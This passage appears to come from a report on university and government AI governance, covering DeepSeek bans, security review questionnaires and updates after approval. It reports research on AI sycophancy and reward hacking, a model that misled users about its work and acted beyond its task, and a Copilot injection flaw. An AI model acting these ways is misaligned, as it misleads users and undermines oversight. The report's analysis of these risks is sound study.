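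A ban like this uses equipment that the IT office already runs. The network blocks the site, procurement staff refuse the purchase, and IT can remove the app from managed computers. Employees don't have to judge whether a particular document is safe to enter.

Some universities also looked at the evidence themselves. After British Columbia banned DeepSeek from its public sector's devices, the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2025) reviewed public information and outside assessments. It found that DeepSeek collected extensive data, used weak encryption and logged users' keystrokes. The university restricted DeepSeek on devices that access its systems, including personal ones.

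The US federal government took longer to act as a whole. Several agencies, including the Navy and the Department of Commerce, had already banned DeepSeek from their devices, according to The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). DHS's order covering all civilian agencies is dated 24 July 2026 and became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) sets out its terms. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency that wants an exception has 60 days to apply in writing to CISA, with a compelling justification. Until the removal is complete, DHS encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic, keep more detailed logs and control what data can leave.

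DHS's reasons are mostly about data. It warned that prompts might carry sensitive information to China, where the government has wide legal powers to obtain it from companies, and that the models might contain malware or other weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's account of the order describes no case in which the Chinese government obtained an agency's data through DeepSeek. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". But an agency loses fairly little from a ban when it can buy a comparable chatbot from another supplier, so weak evidence of harm may be enough to justify one.

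The case for restricting DeepSeek is weaker when a researcher runs a downloaded model on an isolated computer, because only the concern about malware and other weaknesses remains. Buffalo tells its staff and students not to download DeepSeek on university devices at all, though researchers with questions can write to its research office.

The rule on other companies' products is also hard to apply. According to a press report carried in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), "developed using" could mean software that calls a DeepSeek model every day, or any app whose programmer once had DeepSeek's help. Some AI gateways, which pass each request to one of many models, choose the model automatically, so an agency could be sending requests to DeepSeek without knowing it. Agencies can restrict which models a gateway may use. They can also ask suppliers who built the model inside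 a product, but they have to rely on the answer. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) also describes third-party uses as a major tracking problem.

Not all the stated reasons for the bans concern data. Zamer quotes New York's governor objecting to DeepSeek's connection with "foreign government surveillance and censorship". Censorship concerns how a model answers, though the rest of her explanation is about harvesting data and stealing technology secrets.

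### How the University of South Dakota adapts standard controls

The University of South Dakota (USD) modelled the structure of its generative AI security policy on the CIS Controls, a numbered list of basic security measures that many organisations follow. The policy applies ten of the controls to AI. The table lists six of them, with the incidents in which each would have been most useful.

| Standard control | What USD requires for AI | Where it would have helped |
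|---|---|---|
| Software inventory | A list of generative AI tools and accounts, with prompt updates | Finding DeepSeek inside other products |
| Data protection | Labels on sensitive data and AI output; software and browser plug-ins that watch for leaks | The CISA and Eindhoven uploads |
| Account management | Multi-factor login and least privilege; checks on the user's identity, device and location | Limiting what EchoLeak could reach |
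| Training | Approved AI training before anyone uses university data with AI | Careless uploads at Eindhoven |
| Incident response | A plan for detecting, reporting and responding to AI incidents | Deciding who asks OpenAI to delete a file |
| Testing | Regular exercises in which testers attack the systems on purpose | Flaws like EchoLeak |

Little in the table is specific to AI, so USD could write it using existing expertise and ideas about risk. This is the best argument for giving the job to the security office. The browser plug-ins are a good example. USD authorises only four browsers for use with AI so that it can control sensitive data as people type it into a chatbot.

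The policy also controls what each tool can connect to. USD approves ChatGPT for stand-alone use with public and internal data, but nobody may link it to the university's systems. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the only tool approved for a permanent connection to the university's stored files, and it may also handle restricted data. Anthropic's Claude and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI tools to other software, are under review.

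Copilot is also the product in which Aim found EchoLeak. USD's approval could still be sensible, since Microsoft repaired the flaw and every connected assistant carries some risk of this kind. But the approval concentrates the university's most sensitive data in one assistant, so limits on what Copilot can read matter more there than at a university that doesn't connect its files to an assistant.

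Some of the policy reads like a general security checklist with "generative AI" added. For example, it calls for an inventory of the servers that host generative AI, which has little bearing on a tool that runs on Microsoft's computers. The policy sets requirements but doesn't report results, so it is better evidence that the controls fit AI than that they have prevented leaks at USD.

### Why these risks suit a security office

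These controls work best when the office knows what it is protecting. CISA could identify the documents Gottumukkala uploaded, and Leiden knew whose expense claims were on the page. Universities have already sorted much of their information into categories, so a security office can write a rule about student records without predicting what an AI model will do with them.

Breaches are also easier to catch because people can agree on whether one has happened. A log can often show whether a file went to an outside company. Microsoft did not have to debate whether EchoLeak was a security flaw. This clarity makes automatic alarms possible, because software can recognise a student number leaving the network without understanding the document it came from.

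Finally, the office has to be able to act on the breach. Eindhoven could block the sites the same month, Leiden could close a folder, and George Mason could turn a governor's order into a campus ban in two days. None of them needed to change an AI model or know much about how one works.

The approach weakens quickly when these conditions fail, as the federal DeepSeek order shows. An agency can remove the DeepSeek app in an afternoon because it knows what the app is and who controls the devices. Finding a DeepSeek model built into another company's product may take months, and the agency may never be sure it has found them all.

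## Why can a system pass a security review and still behave badly?

The tool that omitted complaints about its reader's office from the summary could pass a careful security review. It sends the file only to an approved supplier, the supplier keeps its promise not to train on the contents, and no outsider gets in. The log shows that the tool opened all two hundred complaints and returned a summary, as the staff member asked.

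Security review does not miss alignment altogether, because some security controls limit what a badly behaved tool can do, even though nobody designed them for that purpose. How much a review misses depends on the behaviour. For each one, it helps to ask whether the standard vendor questionnaire covers it, whether a truthful answer would reveal it, and whether anyone in the organisation would notice it in use. The questionnaire here is the HECVAT, which UMass requires from every supplier of AI products.

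### Telling users what they want to hear

Researchers call this sycophancy. Early tests mostly measured whether models agreed with a user's mistakes. Newer ones also cover "social" sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes four kinds that the ELEPHANT benchmark measures. A model may approve of whatever the user did, soften its criticism, accept the user's account without question, or side with the user in a moral dispute, whichever side the user is on.

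According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the ELEPHANT researchers tested 11 models and found that, on average, they protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than humans did. When given the same moral dispute from each side, the models supported whichever side the user had taken in 48% of cases. If a student and a tutor each described their quarrel to such a chatbot, both could come away believing they were right.

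ELEPHANT dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. But a 2026 study of advice about personal relationships, summarised in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), still found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical.

The HECVAT does not seem to ask about sycophancy. SaltyCloud's guide to its AI questions lists topics such as governance, training data, bias, logging and human oversight, but not sycophancy. The closest topic is how the supplier tunes and validates its model. A supplier could truthfully reply that people review the model's answers, but the security reviewer would learn little about whether the model is sycophantic, because people often like sycophantic answers. *Locating Sycophancy* describes an analysis of people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, collected by Anthropic. Agreement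 with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and the automated raters trained on their choices sometimes picked a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to how a tool behaves, because someone would have to compare its answers across different users to see the problem.

A university could test for slanted summaries without special access to the model by borrowing ELEPHANT's method. A reviewer could ask the tool to summarise the same twenty complaints, posing sometimes as a member of the criticised office and sometimes as an outsider. The reviewer would need to repeat this several times because a model's answers vary. If the insider's summaries consistently contain less criticism, the tool is probably slanting them.

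### Gaming the measure of success

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent appearing to succeed while failing at the real task. Suppose a university told an AI agent to reduce the number of unanswered complaints to zero. The agent could meet that target without helping the students, by sending each of them a one-line acknowledgement and marking the complaint as answered.

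*BAITBENCH* (2026) measured reward hacking in agents that build machine-learning models, a common job in university research. The researchers planted a shortcut in the tasks, which an agent could use or ignore. In some tasks, the training data overlapped with the test data, so a model could score well by recognising cases it had already seen. AI judges then reviewed the agents' final submissions, and 57.1% of their decisions across all agents and tasks classified the submission as a reward hack.

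The rate was 82.5% in the tasks where the same entities appeared in both sets of data, 72.5% where the test data had near-copies elsewhere, and 16.3% in a task whose data contained no real pattern to learn. Agents in that last task often read the test answers, but the judges were instructed to count this as hacking only if the submission used them, which partly explains the low figure.

A prompt that stressed the validity of the result lowered the rate by 6.2 percentage points, from more than half. An organisation that added "do not take shortcuts" to an agent's instructions might get a similarly small benefit.

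Other tests have found much lower rates of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so a buyer's choice of product affects how much reward hacking they get. The two Claude models completed 86% and 89% of their tasks, which shows that a model can do well without cheating. All three models are about a year old or more.

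A buyer can't rely on a single published rate of cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with four types of planted loophole. A model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict whether it would cheat in another. Even within one type, some loopholes were much easier to find and exploit than others.

The HECVAT's topics don't include reward hacking either. A supplier's answer on validation may show that it tests the model, and a detailed answer might include results, but these might not apply to the university's own tasks. Whether anyone notices reward hacking in use depends on how they check. A researcher who tries the finished model on new data will soon see that it doesn't work, but a manager who looks only at the number of unanswered complaints will think the system is working until the students write again.

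### Deceiving users and exceeding the task

OpenAI found both of these behaviours in one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI cancelled the release in late September. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than its predecessor in two areas.

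GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes deceived users about what it had or hadn't done. It also had a problem with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

An assistant can deceive in this sense without wanting to mislead anyone. If it reports that it replied to all 200 students when it replied to only 180, the staff member has a false belief about the work, whatever caused the error. A miscount would do this harm once, but a model that tends to report success will keep doing it.

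The HECVAT does much better on models that exceed their task. Question AILM-01 asks whether the supplier limits the model's privileges by default. HECVAT Pro lists it as critical, with a weight of 10 out of 10, so even a reviewer who reads only the critical questions will see it. The questions about human approval and the tools a model can trigger also apply. HECVAT Pro justifies limiting privileges mainly by pointing to compromised prompts and malicious users, but those limits work just as well when the model exceeds its task on its own.

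A truthful answer in a security review describes the limits on the model, but not how often it goes beyond its instructions within those limits. For example, an assistant with permission to email students about room bookings could also email them about their complaints. Someone would probably notice, because the students would receive the messages and the system would record them.

An assistant's false reports about its own work are hard to catch. The HECVAT's question about logging helps, since a log lets someone compare what the assistant said it did with what it did. But a person has to make the comparison, and a user who believes the job is done has little reason to check.

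The table gives the answers for each behaviour. It is based on commercial guides that paraphrase the HECVAT's questions, so the form itself may cover slightly more.

| Behaviour | Does the HECVAT ask about it? | Would a truthful answer reveal it? | Would anyone notice it in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users what they want to hear | No direct question | Unlikely | Unlikely, because the user tends to like the answer |
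| Gaming the measure of success | No direct question | Perhaps, if the supplier gives test results for similar tasks | Yes, if someone checks the work in another way |
| Deceiving users about its actions | Only indirectly, through logging | No | Only if someone compares its report with the log |
| Exceeding the assigned task | Yes, through permissions, tools and human approval | It reveals the limits, but not how the model behaves within them | Often, if the action affects other people or someone reads the log |

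The claim that security review misses alignment holds up best for sycophancy and worst for exceeding the task.

### The assumptions behind a security review

Before the HECVAT included AI questions, it was mainly a tool for protecting information, and its users still treat it that way. UMass uses it to assess how AI products handle data. EDUCAUSE's conference session *Decoding AI in Vendor Risk* (2025) was meant to show how the new version helps uncover "where your data is going".

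HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' security, offers a certificate for AI systems that covers only security threats. It treats fairness, privacy and safety as separate risks that rank equally with security, and offers a different assessment for AI risk as a whole. By HITRUST's own description, the certificate is not evidence that a chatbot gives fair summaries.

Security reviewers also tend to look for outsiders attacking the system or users being careless with it. That works for a payroll program, which normally does what its programmers wrote unless someone interferes. But a language model learns its behaviour in training, and no programmer wrote the steps it follows to summarise a complaint. HITRUST requires "red teaming", in which testers deliberately attack the system. Testers trying to steal data might find a flaw like EchoLeak, but they would have no reason to check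 whether the assistant is too kind to its user.

The review also relies on the supplier's own statements, which can be honest but still unreliable. Many suppliers build their products on another company's model and may never have tested it for sycophancy. They can answer every question truthfully without knowing how the model responds to a reader who has something to hide.

Finally, reviewers usually approve a product for a level of data, regardless of how people use it, and sycophancy depends heavily on the use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes* lists earlier findings that it varies with the model, the topic, the user's language and even whether a sentence begins with "I believe" or "They believe". As the paper's title indicates, the same model can also behave differently in the chat interface that staff use and in the API, through which other software calls it. The approved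 list has one entry for each tool, even though a tool may be good at summarising meeting minutes and bad at summarising complaints about the person using it.

Some rules do consider how a tool will be used. Palo Alto University requires extra approval for high-risk work, and the White House memorandum treats purpose as a separate decision. These rules let someone ask whether a tool is suitable, but that person must still work out how to test for sycophancy.

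### How often government documents mention misaligned goals

Security offices that copied the government's priorities would have little reason to look for misaligned AI. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines which of 24 AI risks appear in 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, executive orders, agency documents and proposals that never became law.

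| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and security flaws | 332 | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 38 | 10 |
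| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1 |

Almost half of the documents mention security, but fewer than 6% mention AI that pursues its own goals, and only 10 documents (1.5%) set out measures against it in any detail. The documents that do mention AI with misaligned goals are no vaguer about it than others are about privacy or security. Coverage is detailed in 26% of the documents that mention misaligned goals, 26% of those that mention privacy and 22% of those that mention security.

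An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents for these counts, after the researchers had compared several models with human experts on only six documents. A document counted as covering a risk only if it discussed the risk itself, so it could require a person to approve an AI agent's actions and still not count as covering misaligned goals. The collection leaves out general laws that might apply to AI, and none of the 24 categories neatly matches sycophancy. Hung and colleagues warn that few mentions of a risk don't prove that protection against it is weak.

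Their explanation for the pattern fits security offices well. Risks that match an established regulatory category, such as privacy, tend to get more attention. Gaps tend to appear where harm is complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. Slanted summaries fit most of that description, since each one does slight harm and nobody has the job of comparing them.

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project to classify more than 1,000 AI governance documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which published the results, security flaws, governance failures and lack of robustness were among the most covered risks, while interactions among several AI agents were among the least covered. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compares frameworks that auditors use and finds that they cover bias, privacy and security most broadly. Only frameworks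 written specifically for AI agents cover agent risks well.

Some frameworks do cover alignment. The Unified Control Framework, one of 13 sets of recommended measures reviewed in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), includes a control called "implement AI alignment validation system" and links it to the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. An organisation that adopted this framework would at least have to consider the problem. A university might still struggle to carry out the control, since it cannot see how the model was trained and has few staff who could design the tests.

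*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats "loss of control" as a matter of degree, but part of the difficulty is that the term sounds like a remote catastrophe, which a university IT office could hardly prevent. The paper adopts a scale that runs from "deviation", meaning harm that people can contain at low cost, to permanent events that are as severe as possible. An agent that sends unwanted replies to two hundred students would be at the mild end. An IT office can deal with that, and would do so better if its incident form had a place to report an AI system that did something nobody asked for.

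### What developers test

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests that a buyer's security review wouldn't normally include. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) attributes the account of the tests to Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI.

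Suppose OpenAI had released the model inside ChatGPT. A university that had already approved ChatGPT would have had no obvious reason to object, because the encryption, login, contract and promise not to train on users' data could all have stayed the same. A new questionnaire might have produced the same answers, all of them true. The review can't reveal a difference between two models if the supplier treats the data from both in the same way.

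Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, free public documents that accompany a new model and describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. Between them, the cards that OpenAI and Anthropic issued with their main models in 2025 included results on sycophancy, reward hacking and deception, the topics missing from the HECVAT.

The developer writes the system card, so a buyer who relies on it is trusting the developer to choose fair tests and report bad results. Outside evaluators reduce that dependence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have much the same access as Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot block publication. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements that OpenAI made in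 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently on an agreed range of subjects, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These reports may be the best evidence a buyer can get about how a model behaves. A university is less likely to find answers to its everyday questions in them, because evaluators have limited time and will probably spend most of it on severe risks. An evaluator might establish that a model hides its mistakes in long coding tasks, but nobody outside the university is likely to test how it summarises a complaint for the person the complaint is about.

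### Whether buyers use this evidence

It is hard to find a university or government agency that requires its reviewers to read a system card. Some reviewers may read them anyway, since an analyst can look one up without recording it. But this depends on the reviewer's personal interest, and the next reviewer may not bother.

The closest examples involve other kinds of evidence. The University of British Columbia's review of DeepSeek drew on outside assessments, but its findings mainly concerned data and encryption. In Johnson and colleagues' study, an IT director rejected a product because performance information was missing, and could have asked about sycophancy in the same way.

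The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* already tells organisations to obtain the provider's independent assessments (such as an audit report or certification), look for gaps that matter to their own use, and raise any concerns. A reviewer could do the same with a system card or an evaluator's report, which would take perhaps an hour for a major model.

The reviewer would need to know which model the product uses, but a company that sells a complaints database may not name the model's developer. The model card may also describe an earlier version. Rates from two developers are rarely comparable because each designs its own tests. A card based on tests through an API may not accurately predict how the model behaves in the chat interface.

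Even so, the card can help the reviewer ask better questions. A report that the model sometimes overstates what it has done is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because the university can respond by keeping the model away from work that nobody would check.

### Leaving alignment to developers and regulators

A university can reasonably argue that alignment isn't its job. It deploys the model but can't retrain it and has no access to the training data. Testing is also expensive. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* needed 2,225 agent runs in 89 coding environments to study one kind of bad behaviour. If every university repeated such tests on the same few models, they would waste a lot of money learning mostly the same things. A security office that took on this work might also have less time to prevent leaks and attacks, which it does well.

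According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, experts in a large survey assigned primary responsibility for reducing AI risks to developers, regulators and standards bodies. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra supports this arrangement, because the developer found the problem and universities did not have to.

A university can buy vans without crash-testing them itself because car makers must meet legal standards and independent bodies publish crash-test results that a fleet manager can read before choosing. The equivalent arrangements for AI are less complete.

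Developers still largely decide for themselves how to test their models. OpenAI held back a model that failed its tests, but it chose the tests and set the standard, and a company under more commercial pressure might set a lower one. *Signals in the Noise* argues that voluntary self-governance by the leading AI companies is proving inadequate "precisely where it matters most", and that oversight is spread across overlapping rules. In the United States, the 10 federal documents with detailed measures on misaligned goals are a weak basis for leaving the matter to regulators. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. That should help universities elsewhere too, because the companies sell much the same models around the world.

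The test results also have to reach the people who buy AI products. If no reviewer reads a system card, it has no effect on which product the university chooses or which uses it allows. This is the easiest part to fix, because reviewers only need to be able to read a technical report, but someone has to be given the task. An IT office could add a line to its review form asking for the model's name and its latest published test results for honesty, sycophancy and staying within the task.

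The arrangement also assumes that the developer's tests cover what the university does. For the complaint summary they probably don't, because the developer doesn't know who the readers are. The developer also doesn't suffer if the summary is slanted. The experts in the survey expected something similar for AI risks in general, with the public bearing most of the harm if developers and regulators failed.

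The objection is right about testing models, but the university still decides how to use them. It can have someone from another office write the summary, or have a second person read a sample of the complaints. Neither step requires knowing how the model works. The security office may not be the best place to decide on these steps, because the head of student services is more likely to know who would benefit from a flattering summary.

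## Which problems appear only after approval?

When a university approves a payroll program, staff run the version the reviewers saw until the IT office installs a new one. The office can first read the release notes and try the new version on a few machines. An AI service usually runs on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can change the model overnight without changing the product's name, price or contract. A product on the approved list may therefore be running a different model from the one the reviewers saw.

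Other problems would appear even if the model never changed. People may check an AI tool's work less as they get used to it, and institutions that buy the same few models may all make the same mistakes. A review before purchase can't detect either problem, because nobody has used the tool yet.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that evening. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

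*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an OpenAI update made ChatGPT more flattering. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a measure based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main measure that had been limiting flattery.

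The update had passed OpenAI's own review. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the quantitative results and released it. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

Rules about data would not have flagged OpenAI's GPT‑4o update, because it changed how the model answered, not where the data went. A staff member who used ChatGPT to summarise a file of student complaints just after the update might have got a kinder account of their own office than a week earlier. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. Neither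 of OpenAI's two statements mentions the university edition, so it is unclear whether customers such as Cal State received the update.

OpenAI has since changed its process. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it meant this. But updates are still routine. By the time of the withdrawal, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and a university that had reviewed ChatGPT once would have reviewed only one of those versions.

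### A feedback tool that starts to propose grades

An update can also change what a tool is for. *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Poudyal, Internet Policy Review, November 2026) describes a hypothetical university that approves an AI tool to help lecturers prepare feedback. The supplier then updates the tool so that it also suggests a grade for each piece of work and can enter it in the university's records. The lecturer must click "Confirm" to approve each grade, but by then the software has already offered a score and a reason for it.

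Poudyal argues that the university should then approve the tool again. Feedback helps a student learn, whereas a grade records what the student has achieved and often determines whether they can continue. Some universities already have different rules for the two. The University of Sydney allows approved AI tools for feedback and for formative work, which is meant to help students improve, but prohibits AI-driven marks in summative work, which counts towards a result. After the update, staff at Sydney could easily use a permitted tool to break the rules. The University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work, provided that they review the output and remain responsible for the judgement, so the updated tool might be acceptable there.

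Poudyal would require a new review after any of three changes:

- A tool moves from giving feedback to proposing grades.
- A tool takes on a different role in decisions about misconduct.
- A person steps in at a later stage of the assessment than before.

The academic official responsible for assessment would decide whether the old approval still applied. IT and procurement staff would supply most of the evidence about what had changed, and students could help identify harms. The security office might well notice the new connection to the assessment system and would normally check whether the connection was secure, but it would not judge the grading method.

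The official would also need evidence from the university's own students. Poudyal cites a 2023 study in which seven programs for detecting AI-written text wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers. That figure may not apply to newer programs. But a supplier can change the threshold at which its detector flags a text, and the university would not know which students the change affected unless it tested the new version on their writing. One accuracy score is also not enough to judge a feedback tool. When researchers compared feedback from people and from ChatGPT on 200 secondary school essays, people did better on four of five qualities, though the differences were fairly small.

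Poudyal's proposal is sensible but would not have caught the GPT-4o update, because ChatGPT kept the same purpose and people had the same chance to review its answers. A university can usually learn about a tool's new role from the supplier's announcement, but it may have to run tests to find out that the tool has become more flattering.

The way a policy defines AI can also make it outdated when a tool's role changes. According to On EdTech's critical commentary *SUNY's AI policy has two strategic blind spots and it's not alone*, the State University of New York defines an AI system as one that formulates options, and the policy assumes that a person will review them. An update that lets a tool act by itself would create a situation the policy wasn't written for.

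### The cost of approving a tool again

Repeating the full review after every update is impractical. Syracuse University offers eight approved AI tools. If each changed as often as GPT-4o did in its first year, the university's reviewers would have about 40 re-approvals a year, or one every nine days. Academic committees are even slower. In the Times Higher Education opinion piece *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*, McIntosh gives the example of a working group that takes 14 months to write an assessment policy. He thinks universities shouldn't hurry such groups, because careful deliberation makes their decisions legitimate.

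Many institutions therefore leave users to deal with the problem. Southern Methodist University (SMU) warns that a tool it approves for one class of data today may later have different capabilities or requirements. It also tells staff that approval of a product doesn't extend to every plugin, agent or connected service. This is good advice, but staff have no obvious way to learn that a model has changed. SMU's IT office says it will update its list when new tools appear, when contracts change, or when it adds security and privacy controls, but it doesn't mention changes in how a model answers.

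There are three cheaper options between a full review and a warning, and they catch different things.

| Option | Would it have helped with the GPT-4o update? | Would it help with the grading feature? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version: use a dated copy of the model that the supplier doesn't alter | Yes, if the product allows it | No, because the supplier can add the feature to the software around the model | The model ages, and the supplier eventually retires it |
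| Retesting: run the same local cases again after a change | Yes, if the cases test for flattery and someone ran them that weekend | Only if someone adds cases on grading | Staff time to write the cases and mark the answers |
| Change notice: the supplier announces updates in advance | Probably not, because OpenAI didn't know about the flattery | Yes | Someone has to read the notices and act on them |

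Researchers often pin a model to a fixed version so that others can repeat their work. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) pinned one of Google's Gemini models to build an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5. A university can often do the same with software it builds on a supplier's API, but staff who use an ordinary chat product usually get whichever version the supplier is running. Downloading an open-weight model is the most complete form of pinning, because the model stays the same until somebody replaces it.

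EduPanel also shows why retesting is harder than comparing two scores. Dong and colleagues ran their judge on Gemini and then on a GPT model. The average error against the consensus of human raters was almost the same, at 0.85 points for Gemini and 0.87 for GPT. But the Gemini version overrated the visual side of the videos by an average of 0.67 points, while the GPT version was off by only 0.06. A university that looked only at average error would have concluded that swapping the models made no difference.

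The results also vary without any update. When Dong and colleagues ran the same system again, its average error against their reference scores went from 0.55 to 0.60. A university would have to run its test cases several times before an update to learn how much the answers normally vary. Otherwise it might blame the update for a random difference, or dismiss a real change as chance.

Change notices are the cheapest option, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. But a notice can describe only what the supplier knows. A notice for the April update might have mentioned better use of feedback and memory, which sounds like an improvement.

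Someone also has to read the notices. McIntosh suggests naming a person or small team to follow AI developments and find out how staff are using the tools, with a standing right to report to the relevant committee. The committee would decide in advance what it must be told and would keep all its powers. The same person or team could also run the local cases, so this plan is more realistic than 40 reviews a year.

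A few published rules also apply after a tool is purchased. United States University's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* aims to set requirements for approving, testing, monitoring and retiring AI tools. Requiring monitoring is a good start, but its value depends on whether anyone checks the tools' answers or only their security settings.

### When people stop checking

Most AI rules rely on people reviewing its output. A staff member checking AI summaries of two hundred complaints may do this carefully in the first month, find nothing wrong, and then begin to skim. The institution would see no difference, since the same person would still be signing off the summaries.

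Several recent experiments have measured how often people accept wrong answers from AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems, mostly of a kind in which the obvious answer is wrong. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. People with access used it on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, they scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

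In one experiment, 359 participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

Relying on a good tool is often reasonable. If those gains and losses held in general, access to the chatbot would raise people's overall scores whenever it was right more than about three times in eight, and current models are right far more often than that on ordinary office work. But rules requiring human review exist for the few cases in which the tool is wrong, and in those cases people did worse than if they had worked alone.

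Bonuses and immediate feedback help people reject wrong AI advice, but not enough. In the third experiment, which had 450 participants, half received 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. In a separate experiment with a model that was usually wrong, people working alone got 27% of the questions right, and people using the model got 9%. Paying for correct answers raised the model users' score only to 16%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. University employees seldom get a bonus for catching an AI error or find out right away that a summary left something out.

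Experienced professionals can also be misled by wrong AI suggestions in their own field, not only by those in online puzzle experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The study didn't use a real AI tool, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, so it shows how people respond to bad advice rather than how often they get it.

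The teaching-video study gives a more encouraging result. Twelve experts scored the videos alone, then saw the AI judge's scores, some of which the researchers had deliberately altered. The experts knew that the judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors, large ones more often than small ones, and wrongly objected to 10% of the judge's good scores. Where the researchers had left the judge's scores alone, the experts' own average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw them. Scoring the videos first may have protected the experts from the judge's errors. Poudyal's lecturer, who sees a proposed grade before forming a view, would not have that protection.

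Even in this favourable setting, the experts missed more than half of the planted errors. Checking also takes effort, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human oversight of AI weakens over time, because extended use wears away the attention and skill it requires. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one request after another stop reading them. Their position paper draws on other people's research, some of it from aviation and medicine, and long-term studies of office staff would be better evidence. They suggest that deployers train people to recognise fatigue, rotate the job of overseer, and make sure that staff keep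 doing enough of the work themselves to stay good at it.

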